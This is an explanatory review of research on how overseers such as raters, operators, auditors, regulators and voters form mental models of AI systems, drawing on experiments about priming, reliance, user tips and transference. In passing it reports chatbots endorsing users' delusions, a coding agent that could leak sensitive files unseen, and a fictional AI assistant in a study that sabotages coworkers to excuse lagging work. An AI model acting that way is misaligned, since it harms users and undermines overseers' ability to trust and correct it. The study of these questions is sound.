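# How human overseers form and correct mental models of AI systems they cannot observe directly

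## What is a mental model of an AI system, and why do overseers depend on one?

A mental model of an AI system is a person's internal picture of what the system does, how it works and what it will do next. The idea comes from cognitive psychology, and researchers in human-computer interaction borrowed it to explain how people reason about machines. The workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) notes that they have increasingly applied it to AI since 2018.

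Overseers are the people who can approve, correct, restrict or stop an AI system. They include the rater who scores a chatbot's answers, the operator who supervises a software agent, auditors, regulators, legislators and, through politics, the public. Few of them can watch a system for long. Much of what they know comes from secondhand reports, such as news stories, colleagues' accounts and company statements, and only some comes from direct evidence, meaning behaviour they have seen themselves. They rely on a mental model to fill in the rest. Even an overseer with a complete record of a system's past behaviour would need one, because most oversight decisions concern behaviour that has not happened yet. For example, an operator deciding whether to leave an agent running overnight can rely only on what she expects it to do.

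Specialists in the safety of aircraft, cars and medical devices have long held that people control a machine better when they understand it. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett et al., 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understand how it works are better able to override unsafe behaviour than drivers who know only the interface. The European Union's AI Act calls for effective human oversight, which the paper describes as the ability to notice, question and intervene. Overseers need some idea of how a system behaves when it is working correctly to notice that it has gone wrong.

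According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model lets a person interpret a system, predict what it will do, mentally simulate it and know its limits. Most people's models are rougher. Donald Norman, whose writing from 1983 onwards set many of the terms of the subject, observed that mental models are incomplete, unstable and unscientific, and that people value them more for being useful than for being accurate.

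### The developer's account

Developers have a picture of the system too, which Norman called the conceptual model. As Schulz restates his distinction in *From Mental Models to Algorithmic Imaginaries*, developers design a system for a purpose, while users explain it to themselves from past experience and often use it in ways the developers did not foresee. Developers cannot give users the conceptual model directly. Users meet only the "system image", the design as it appears to them, which the Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* compares to a text, open to interpretation. For an overseer who never uses the system, that image consists only of documents. These may include a news story, a press release and perhaps a system card, which is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks.

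An overseer can agree with the developer's account on every point, though, and still be wrong about the system. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, by Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, studied WordBot, a neural network that gives one-word hints to help a human partner guess a secret word. WordBot had access to a database of common-sense facts, in which Paris is the capital of France and the home of the Louvre, but its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". A person who had read only the design documents would have expected better hints. Gero and colleagues therefore based their conceptual model on both the design and an analysis of how WordBot actually played.

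### What a mental model contains

For example, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, built a music recommender called AuPair that runs internet radio stations. A listener starts a station by naming an artist. She can then rate songs, say that one is too mellow, make the station favor garage rock, or exclude anything from the 1980s.

A listener who knows this much has a functional model, meaning she knows what she can do with AuPair. A structural model adds how and why it works. AuPair judges artists to be similar when people describe them in similar words. It draws those words from sources such as music charts and Facebook pages, and gives more weight to distinctive words than to common ones. When a station goes wrong, a listener with a structural model has a reason to steer with "Merseybeat" rather than "oldies", since the broader word might describe half the artists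 in the library. A listener with only a functional model has to try words until one works.

Structural knowledge took little time to teach. Kulesza and colleagues tested 62 people aged 18 to 35, only one of whom reported prior familiarity with computer science. One group had a 15-minute tutorial on operating AuPair. The other had the same tutorial plus 15 minutes on how AuPair worked, and it scored higher on comprehension questions both that day and after five days of free use.

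Gero and colleagues divide mental models by subject into global behaviour, local behaviour and knowledge distribution. Global behaviour is what the system does at large scale. For example, WordBot had no memory of earlier rounds. Local behaviour is what the system does in a single output, such as when WordBot hinted with an antonym, as it sometimes did. Knowledge distribution is which topics the system knows well or badly. WordBot's hints were bad 35% of the time for places and 11% of the time for food, a difference that a player could easily miss.

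The same division applies to AuPair. Adjusting a station in response to the listener's feedback is global behaviour, and choosing a particular song to follow another is local behaviour. The system's knowledge was a library of about 36,000 songs by some 5,300 artists, all from the research team's own collections, so listeners with different tastes would find gaps. One participant recognised this, praising the system but complaining about the selection. A listener who did not might conclude that the station was ignoring her instructions, so her wrong belief about the system's knowledge would lead to a wrong belief about its global behaviour.

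People also think about AI in ways that neither scheme captures. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that some researchers treat people's models as analogies with familiar things, or as pictures of the system as a kind of person. They also found that some researchers evaluate what people think of one particular system, while others study lay theories about a whole class of systems. A voter with a view on "AI", for example, may have a theory of the class but no model of any particular system.

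### Four kinds of limited sight

How much of a mental model is guesswork depends on how much of the system the person who holds it can see. For example, if a large streaming service ran a recommender like AuPair, various people might have some say over it.

A legislator drafting a bill on recommendation algorithms may have no access to the algorithms themselves. She knows the service from the press, constituents' letters and the company's testimony. Members of the public are in the same position with most of the AI systems their votes affect. Regulators often start there too, before they use any powers they have to demand more information.

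A listener to a personalised music station hears every song it plays but can't observe how the system chose them. Raters who compare chatbot answers are in the same position, as are many operators. They have plenty of direct evidence of how the system behaves in the cases they see, but quite different mechanisms could have produced the same outputs, and the outputs alone may not show which one did.

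An editor responsible for what the service plays to a million people sees only samples or summaries of a long record, perhaps a few dozen playlists and a weekly digest of complaints. Supervisors of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks across files, applications and websites, are in much the same position. They may read only a closing report and part of a log. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues give an example of a problem a supervisor could miss. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list files that version-control software should leave out of the shared record. A programmer who mistakenly believes that a coding agent cannot read the listed files may let it send sensitive data to an outside company, and the finished code may show no trace of this. Research on human feedback has modeled this kind of partial view mathematically.

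An auditor may have a far better view than any of these people, but he still sees behaviour only under test. He opens dummy accounts, feeds them songs of his choosing and records the results. He can repeat and vary the test, which the listener cannot easily do. Yet he observes only how the service treats dummy accounts during an audit, and he has to assume that it treats real listeners the same way. Outside evaluators who examine an AI model before its release face the same problem.

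These limits can pile up. A regulator who reads a summary of an auditor's tests has seen neither the system nor the tests.

### How researchers measure a mental model

Nobody can observe a mental model directly either. Researchers infer it from what people say and do, and the method they choose affects what they find.

The most concrete way to test a person's mental model is to have them predict the system's output. In the experiment behind *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), participants saw eight inputs to a classifier that sorted items into forged and authentic. They guessed its verdict on each one, rated their confidence from 0 to 6 and wrote down their reasons. The reasons matter because a correct prediction does not show that a person knows why the output occurs, as Block and Ragan point out in *Micro-entries* (2020). *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a guide to such methods, also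 asks researchers to give a clear rationale for their choice of cases. That choice matters because success on eight ordinary cases is weak evidence that someone could foresee a rare failure, which is often what an overseer most needs to foresee.

In a think-aloud protocol, people voice their thoughts as they work. Gero and colleagues recorded 11 people from IBM as they played with WordBot. Of the 100 remarks that the researchers coded, the largest group (18) concerned unexpected moves. Some players kept inventing justifications for hints that were plainly no help, a habit that a prediction score would not have revealed. But transcripts take a long time to analyse, and Block and Ragan warn that people tend to stop talking when the mental load is high. The transcripts therefore contain less detail about the difficult moments, and prompting people to say more may disturb the thinking under study.

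In a larger survey, Gero and colleagues had 89 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, play the game with hints from WordBot and then answer questions about it. Those who lost more often were more inclined to believe, wrongly, that WordBot remembered past games (a mean rating of 4.4, against 3.6 among those who won more). Because the researchers could not control who won, a more accurate mental model may have helped people win, or winning may have helped them form one.

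More generally, surveys are weak because people misjudge their own understanding. Kulesza and colleagues therefore tested participants with six multiple-choice questions. They weighted each answer by the number of options the participant felt able to rule out, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. Over the five days, listeners without the extra tutorial raised their rating of their own understanding from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about level with the other group, but their test scores did not change significantly. If the researchers had asked only about confidence, they would have reported learning that the test results did not support.

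Another measure is reliance, which means acting on a system's output without doing or checking the work oneself. Rismani and colleagues asked 48 people with limited knowledge of AI writing assistants to use one to write a cover letter under time pressure. They planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions and looked at what the writers accepted. Reliance is the closest of these measures to oversight itself, but it is hard to infer from it what the writer believes. A writer may accept a faulty sentence because she trusts the tool, is short of time or did not notice the mistake.

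The methods can also disagree. *Metrics for Explainable AI* cites a study in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it. It also cites a 1984 experiment by Berry and Broadbent in which people could run a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. The guide therefore recommends using more than one method. Block and Ragan also want people to write short notes many times during a session about what they have noticed and why they believe it, because a single measurement at the end misses how their mental model changed.

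### Accurate, favourable and useful

People debating trust in AI often confuse three separate questions: whether a mental model is accurate, whether it is favourable and whether it leads to good decisions. A listener may know exactly how AuPair picks songs and still dislike nearly all of them. In the experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, the soundness of participants' models at the end did not predict their satisfaction with the playlists. Participants whose models had improved most were somewhat more satisfied, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

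People can also have a more accurate mental model and still make worse decisions. Rismani and colleagues showed one group of writers a video on how to use the assistant and another group a video that also explained how it works. They expected the second group to catch more of the planted mistakes. That group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but its letters contained more grammatical errors and it tended to accept a higher share of the flawed suggestions. Rismani and colleagues suspect overtrust, in which people who are confident that they understand a tool become too confident in its output.

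This is one small experiment on novices, and its pilot results went in the opposite direction. Among the eight pilot participants, flawed suggestions made up 22% of those the functional group accepted and 11% of those the structural group accepted. The main study's result still makes sense, because a writer deciding how closely to check a language model's suggestions needs to know how often that particular model gets its grammar wrong, and knowing how it produces sentences doesn't tell them that.

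A false model can also lead to the right decision by luck, as when a regulator blocks a system over a rumoured fault and the system turns out to have a different fault that justifies the decision. Two auditors who both correctly expect one error in every hundred outputs may reach opposite verdicts if one imagines the system making playlists and the other imagines it writing prescriptions. A rise in public or professional trust therefore improves oversight where people had trusted the system too little, but harms it where they already trusted the system too much.

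## What do people believe about an AI system before they have seen it act?

Even a legislator who has never used a chatbot has some idea of what chatbots are like. That idea is her prior, the belief a person holds before seeing a given piece of evidence. She will interpret any demonstration she later sees in light of this prior, and if she never sees one, she will vote based on the prior alone.

Researchers study how priors form by giving randomly assigned groups different descriptions of the same system and comparing what the groups then believe. The participants in the experiments below were members of the public, mostly Americans who take part in online studies for pay, and not professional overseers. The results therefore apply most directly to voters and other people who are new to a system.

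### How far a short description goes

For *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues asked 310 people to try a chatbot for mental health support and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says*, the researchers told one group that the chatbot was an ordinary text-completion program with no motives. They told a second group that it had learned empathy in training, and warned a third that it was manipulative and would be nice only to sell them a service. The descriptions were unrelated to the software, since about half of each group talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, a large language model, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

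Most people believed what they were told about the chatbot, unless they were told it was manipulative. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told that it was caring believed this afterwards, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, suggested that the warning made people more suspicious in general and left them to form their own opinion. Timing may also matter, because the researchers asked about the chatbot's motives after a conversation of up to half an hour. Someone who expected a sales pitch and never got one could reasonably have stopped believing that the chatbot was manipulative.

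The descriptions also changed how people rated the chatbot. These are the mean ratings that Pataranutaporn and colleagues report for the GPT-3 users, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement about the chatbot | Told "caring" | Told "no motives" | Told "manipulative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| It is empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
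| It gave effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| It was repetitive | 5.20 | 5.70 | 5.37 |
| It often made no sense | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.88 |

Only the differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. People noticed the repetition whatever they had heard beforehand. One explanation is that users can see when a chatbot repeats itself, but half an hour of conversation gives them little evidence of whether it is trustworthy, so they rely on the description.

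With ELIZA, the descriptions made no detectable difference to trust, with mean ratings of 1.83 for "caring", 1.88 for "no motives" and 2.02 for "manipulative". MIT News attributes the contrast to GPT-3's greater capabilities, but ELIZA also performed so badly that no description could have helped it much. Users in every group strongly agreed (means above 6 out of 7) that it was repetitive and often made no sense. An overseer who relies on a fluent modern chatbot may not see such obvious signs that their expectations are wrong.

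### What people add to a description

Public messages about AI often describe a system indirectly, by likening it to something familiar. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos about language models, each under five minutes. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three shared a narrator, an introduction, a conclusion and an explanation of how the models learn from data.

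In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. People who had watched the companion video gave a mean rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings both for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for what the researchers called "emotional" capacities, which included free will and self-awareness (2.15 against 1.62). Every group rated physiological capacities near the bottom of the scale.

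The companion video had mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but viewers also inferred others for themselves. When Chen and colleagues left those five out of the analysis, the difference remained, so viewers were not simply repeating what they had heard.

Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their answers. Viewers rated their confidence at 4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for non-viewers, although viewers as a whole attributed about as much of a mind to the models as non-viewers did. A short briefing may likewise make an overseer feel better informed, regardless of what it contains.

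*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) examines autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, and sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, which stories about AI tend to conflate. Across four experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, a fictional office assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then gave up its calculations to read about wind. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze.

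In the first two experiments, each description covered either Corion's sentience or its autonomy, and readers inferred the other. People told that Corion was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people told it was not. People told that it was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher than people told it was not. In the third and fourth experiments, every description covered both traits, so some people read about a Corion that felt pleasure but could not switch itself on. Each trait then had only a small effect on ratings of the other.

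The same thing could easily happen with a news story about an AI agent that plans its own work. If the story doesn't mention whether the agent feels anything, many readers will form a view anyway. These experiments suggest that a writer can prevent much of this by addressing the point explicitly.

### Whether the new beliefs affect decisions

The evidence is mixed on whether people who think an AI system has a mind trust it more. In the mental health experiment, the group that heard the chatbot was caring rated it as more trustworthy. In the first video experiment, however, people who had seen the companion video trusted the outputs of language models less than those who had seen the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). The mental health experiment measured trust in a chatbot that offers sympathy, while the video experiment measured trust in language models' outputs in general. A person might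 think of a language model as a kind friend and still want to check its facts.

Chen and colleagues measured reliance in a second experiment in August 2025. Their 604 participants answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading responses from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's responses contradicted themselves. For example, one stated that it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then added that diving there is completely banned.

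The companion video again led people to credit language models with more of a mind, but it did not make them rely on Theta more. Participants gave the same answer as Theta between 74% and 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The groups differed only in their response to Theta's self-contradictory answers. Participants overall accepted 62% of these, while those who had watched the machine video accepted 57%, although they accepted consistent answers as often as the others did. Perhaps an explanation of how a language model produces text made them read more critically. The stakes were low, though, and real chatbots are unlikely to contradict themselves half the time.

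The autonomous version of Corion made people more inclined to see AI as harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy, though the effect was small. The sentient version did so only in the second experiment, where the text did not say whether Corion was autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues suspect that sentience had this effect because it made readers think of autonomy. Both traits also tended to make people more willing to agree that AI systems deserve respect and fair treatment.

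Neither trait reliably changed support for banning advanced AI. Autonomy had no effect in any experiment. Sentience raised support in the second, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth, the largest, with 1,451 people. A person's general outlook could explain why people who saw AI as more harmful were also more in favour of bans (the correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.58). If so, a single alarming description might increase fear a little without changing policy views. The questions about bans also covered topics that have little to do with a story about an office assistant, such as "AI-enhanced humans".

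Even if a campaigner shows that a message changed what people think AI is, the message may not change how they use AI or vote on it. These experiments tested only one message at a time, though, and repeated messages might have a larger effect.

### When a chatbot answers in kind

An operator's or rater's opinion of a chatbot can greatly affect how it behaves when they talk to it, because a language model's replies depend on what the user writes. A voter's opinion has no such direct effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a user who expects kindness writes warmly, the model replies in the same tone, and the user takes this as proof that she was right. In the same way, a suspicious user writes coldly, gets colder replies and grows more suspicious.

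To look for this loop, the researchers used two programs that score how positive or negative a message is. When GPT-3 users thought the chatbot was manipulative, both the user's and the chatbot's messages became more negative as the conversation went on, according to both programs. The evidence for a loop is weaker when users thought the chatbot was caring. The chatbot's messages became slightly more positive, but this trend was statistically significant with only one of the programs, and the users' own messages showed no significant trend.

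The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, because the researchers grouped conversations for this analysis by the motive that users reported afterwards, and users were not randomly assigned to these groups. A user might have decided that the chatbot was manipulative because the conversation was frustrating for some other reason. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?* (2023), Ed Finn, one of the researchers, said that mistrust breeds deeper mistrust and that a user who starts off badly finds it very hard to regain trust. That is plausible, but we can't tell from a single-session experiment how long the mistrust lasts.

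Later research supports the general idea that users and chatbots influence each other. *PRISM-X* (2026) scored user and model turns separately for traits such as sycophancy and relationship-seeking, and found influence in both directions. On one of these traits, the user's effect on the model was nearly twice as large as the model's effect on the user (coefficients of 0.139 and 0.074).

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses the chat logs of people with delusions, many of whom believed that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made it sentient. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs significantly better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. These cases are extreme and give little indication of how often chatbots and ordinary users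 influence each other in this way, but they suggest that a chatbot can help sustain a false belief about itself.

If a tester suspects that a model is hostile and questions it aggressively, some of the hostility she finds may be a response to her tone. To find out how much, she would need to compare her results with those of a tester who had no particular expectations.

### Tips from other users

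People also learn about AI systems from other users, who may be wrong. *Evaluating What Others Say* (Do, Brachman and colleagues, 2024) tested how much harm these mistakes do. The study used an IBM system that turns an English sentence into a small program. For example, a user might ask it to email her whenever someone registers for an event. The researchers took 12 user comments from an earlier study, each explaining how the user thought the system worked. One user said that passive sentences worked best, but the system handles active and passive sentences alike.

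The participants were 39 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who all practised with the system first. Then 26 of them read three comments each and judged whether each was accurate. Fifteen of these 26 could also test each comment by giving the system three sentences of their own, and then judged the comment again. The other 13 participants used the system without seeing any comments.

Do and colleagues report that 69.23% of the readers (18 out of 26) misjudged at least one comment. This is less alarming than it sounds, because each reader judged three comments. About 70% of the readers' initial judgements were correct, and at that rate roughly two-thirds of people would make at least one mistake in three attempts. Their tendency to believe inaccurate comments is more worrying. They wrongly rejected only 5 of the 44 accurate comments they saw but believed 18 of the 34 inaccurate ones,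 so they did no better than chance at spotting inaccurate comments.

Yet the inaccurate comments had no significant effect on readers' mental models, which the researchers measured by asking how far readers agreed with ten statements about the system (p = 0.50). The study was too small to show that false reports are harmless. With 26 people, a conventional test has a good chance of detecting only a large effect, a correlation of roughly 0.5, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. Averaging the ten answers made an effect even easier to miss, because a reader who believed a false comment about the passive voice might change her answer to only one statement.

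These readers also had protections that an overseer may lack. Do and colleagues suggest that practice with the system may have outweighed the comments, since people trust what they have experienced more than what they have heard. They add that a single comment from an unknown user is not very persuasive, and cite earlier research in which people gave more weight to experts and to groups that agreed. A regulator may never have used the system, and may have read the same false claim in several newspapers, each quoting an expert.

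Being able to test the comments made people's mental models of the system more accurate. Testers' accuracy scores rose from 4.51 to 4.99 out of 7, while those of people who only read the comments fell from 4.83 to 4.66, a significant difference between the groups. Testers improved most in understanding what information the system has, such as which applications it recognises, perhaps because a user can check that by changing a word. But they don't seem to have become much better at telling which comments to believe. Only 4 of the 15 testers changed a verdict on any comment, while their average confidence in their verdicts rose from 5.31 to 5.98.

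Participants in all three groups wrote comments for future users, and 39 of these 117 comments were wrong. The testers did no better than the others: 17 of their 45 comments were wrong. Such mistakes could last much longer in a workplace. Suppose staff at a child-welfare agency use a computer-generated risk score and nobody has explained how the software calculates it. They would compare notes, and senior staff might end up teaching a plausible guess to new recruits. A half-hour session with comments from strangers can't show how far such a guess would spread, or whether anyone would correct it.

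### News and fiction

Some researchers think that many people's priors about AI come from stories. Pataranutaporn, who worked on the mental health experiment, told Scientific American that our ideas about AI come from films such as *Star Wars*, *Blade Runner* and *Ex Machina*. He attributed his own more positive view to *Doraemon*, a cartoon about a helpful robot cat that he grew up with in Asia. Nina Beguš, a Berkeley researcher who had no part in the experiment, shares his worry about the influence of fiction and wants artists to depict the technology more accurately. Finn complained to ASU News that stories about killer robots and superintelligence don't describe what these systems do. None of the three supported these informed opinions with a measurement of how a film changed its viewers' beliefs.

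Studies that describe news coverage or survey the public also don't show whether coverage changes what people believe about AI. Pauketat and colleagues cite work on the prominence of sentience in news about AI, and note that the word "robot" first appeared in a play in which robots rebelled against humanity. They also cite surveys in which American adults became more likely to expect harm from AI between 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 48% agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction. Frightening coverage may have made people more fearful, people who were already afraid may have sought it out, or both fear and coverage may have increased because AI systems were becoming more powerful. Comparing headline counts with survey results isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

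Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news after the release of ChatGPT might explain why sentience raised support for bans in their second experiment and lowered it in their third. But the third experiment was also the first to describe autonomy and sentience side by side, which could explain the change equally well. Chen and colleagues found that people in August 2025 rated language models' cognitive capacities lower than people had nine months earlier (5.22 against 5.58, on the same questions). They suggest that people had become more familiar with the technology, but news coverage could also have caused the drop, and their data can't separate the two.

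To measure the effect of a news story or a film, researchers would have to choose at random who sees it. The video experiment comes closest of those described here, but the researchers wrote the videos themselves, showed each person one video once and measured beliefs in the same session. Voters hear many conflicting messages over several years, from sources they trust to different degrees. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which messages would have the most influence.

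Companies have an interest in what people believe about an AI system before they see it act. Pataranutaporn warned that marketers will want a product to seem empathetic or trustworthy even if the software is biased or flawed. He proposed something like a nutrition label for AI, listing the data behind a model, the biases its developers had tested for and how people might misuse it. Such a label would give people more useful information than a slogan, provided they trusted whoever wrote it.

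## When do people judge one AI system by what they know of others?

People often have to judge an AI system that nobody has described to them in detail. Suppose an official in Ohio must decide whether to approve software that calculates disability benefits. She has never seen it run, but she has read that Michigan's software got most of its calculations wrong. She may well expect Ohio's software to fail too, even if a different company built it.

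Spillover happens when evidence about one system changes a person's judgement of another. In one example, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found in *Algorithmic Transference* that people generalise from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalise from one person's failure to other people. The paper's term for this is algorithmic transference.

### How a category fills the gaps

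Longoni and colleagues explain transference with social identity theory, which describes how people sort themselves and others into groups. The official knows little about Ohio's software except that it is an AI system, so she groups it with other AI systems. These are an out-group for her, meaning a group she does not belong to. People tend to see members of an out-group as more alike than members of their own group, a tendency psychologists have documented for race, religion, nationality and profession. If the official believes that AI systems are much alike (a belief researchers call perceived homogeneity), she will treat Michigan's software as a fair sample of the rest and transfer the news about it to Ohio's. She would be slower to do this with a human clerk, because she knows how much people vary.

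Longoni and colleagues tested whether people see algorithms as an out-group by asking 300 crowdworkers how far various algorithms and people belonged to their own group. The mean rating was 1.86 out of 7 for algorithms and 5.34 for people. This is weak support for the theory, since people would presumably give other machines low ratings too. The theory depends more on whether people see algorithms as alike, and whether that belief makes them apply bad news about one algorithm to others.

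### News stories about a failure

Longoni and colleagues ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 Americans recruited online. The research predates ChatGPT, and most of the systems in the studies calculated government benefits or checked claims for fraud.

In one study, participants read a news article about a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state of Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half of them read that an algorithm had made the cut, and the other half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Two more studies used the same method with other articles:

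| Failure in the article | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in home care | 205 crowdworkers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Wrong welfare payments | 300 people, representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| False accusations of fraud | 202 people trained or working in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |

The effect size is the difference between the two means divided by the typical spread of the answers. An effect size of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would be more pessimistic than a randomly chosen reader of the other story about 60% of the time. This modest effect was just as large among people with a technical background, so an overseer can't assume that general technical knowledge protects her from it.

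However, nobody in these studies rated the second algorithm without first reading about a failure, so some of the gap may come from a prior belief that algorithms make such mistakes more often than people do. In several later studies, Longoni and colleagues told all participants that between 35% and 40% of benefits calculations are inaccurate, and the gap remained. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because they did not give separate figures for algorithms and people.

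### Whether perceived similarity is the cause

Longoni and colleagues asked 502 people to rate the similarity of the algorithms, or the people, doing this kind of work across the country. Participants rated algorithms as more alike than people (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7), and this gap was much larger than the gap in expected failures (5.44 against 4.77). In a statistical model, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failures, and the remaining difference was no longer significant.

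The same study tested two other explanations. One was ignorance, but people who scored high on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms showed transference as strongly as those who scored low. The other was that people blame a human mistake on circumstances, such as a bad day, and an algorithm's mistake on the algorithm itself. Participants made this distinction, but it didn't explain their predictions. The evidence that perceived similarity explains transference is only correlational, though. Participants rated similarity after predicting whether the second algorithm would fail, and some may have chosen a rating that justified their prediction.

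A further study, with 403 people, avoided this problem by changing how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read a note saying that states hire different contractors to train their algorithms, so the algorithms have very little in common. Participants who did not read the note expected another algorithm to fail more than another person (5.28 against 4.39). Among those who did, the difference was not significant (4.64 against 4.45). If people simply disliked algorithms, the note should not have reduced the difference so much. But the note stated outright that the algorithms would be hard to group together, so some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

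People also differ in how much they transfer their judgment of one AI system to another. Longoni and colleagues asked 400 people how uncomfortable they were with new technology, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transference was stronger among people who were more uncomfortable, and the researchers could detect it only in those who scored above 3.17, slightly below the average of 3.41.

### Adding a human

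Transference also disappeared when a person made the final decision. In a study of 304 people, two of the three groups read that Michigan's algorithm had miscalculated disability benefits. One of these groups then rated how likely an algorithm that would make the final decision in Ohio was to fail, and gave a mean rating of 5.39. The other rated an algorithm that would help a person decide, and gave a mean of 4.30. That was close to the 4.60 from the third group, who read about one person's failure and rated another person.

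Longoni and colleagues argue that people do not see a human and an AI working together as an out-group. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes. A real supervisor might miss them, as did the writers who accepted planted errors from an AI assistant.

A human in the loop may also take the blame for a failure. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) compared reactions to a technician's success and failure. Among the 219 participants who read about a technician with AI support, failure lowered trust in the technician on all three measures. Trust in the AI did not change significantly, though the sample was too small to rule out a change. If the AI had contributed to such a failure, people might not become as wary of it as they should.

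### Effects on willingness to use other systems

People can't usually choose whether a clerk or an algorithm calculates their benefits, but they can choose whether to apply. Longoni and colleagues therefore asked participants how likely they would be to apply for a service in their own state after reading about a failure elsewhere. Higher numbers here mean more reluctance, on a scale from 1 to 7:

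| Service | Participants | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 299 | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Cash assistance for families | 201 | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Help with consumer complaints | 200 | 4.36 | 3.56 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but the expectation that the second algorithm would make mistakes explained only about 25% to 30% of each. Participants may have had other reasons for reluctance, such as not wanting a machine to decide their case at all. They were also only imagining that they needed help, and someone who can't pay the rent might apply anyway.

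Another study links transference to trust in institutions. After reading that an algorithm for preventing child abuse had failed a police department in Pennsylvania, people rated their trust in a Rhode Island police department that used an algorithm at 2.52 out of 7. Those who read about a person's failure instead rated their trust in a department that employed a person at 4.02.

Spillover can also happen when people try out algorithms for themselves. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) describes an experiment in which people did several tasks with algorithmic help. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports that in this experiment, one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. Richardson and colleagues explain this through "human-AI collective efficacy",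 roughly a person's confidence in what people and AI can achieve together. On this account, a user who knows that algorithms differ might still avoid the next one because she doubts that working with algorithms suits her.

### When an AI seems to do wrong on purpose

News stories describe AI systems that deceive or sabotage, as well as ones that make mistakes such as miscalculating a benefit. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested whether moral judgements also spill over from one AI system to others. Unlike the work by Longoni and colleagues, it included a comparison in which nothing went wrong.

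In their first experiment, 720 American adults were told about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted its coworkers' work before a deadline. In the other, it followed standard procedure and downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants, or human assistants, in general were to do immoral things, such as breaking the law.

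The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story but named the assistant Ezal. It also asked about "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general" instead of assistants. These are the mean ratings of how likely each group is to act immorally, from 1 to 7:

| Group | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
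| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, a single saboteur damaged the reputation of assistants of its own kind, whether AI or human, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the second, a saboteur damaged the reputation of its whole kind only when it was an AI. Sabotage by an AI also made people less likely to think AIs deserve moral concern (3.65 against 4.28), while sabotage by a human had no significant effect on concern for humans.

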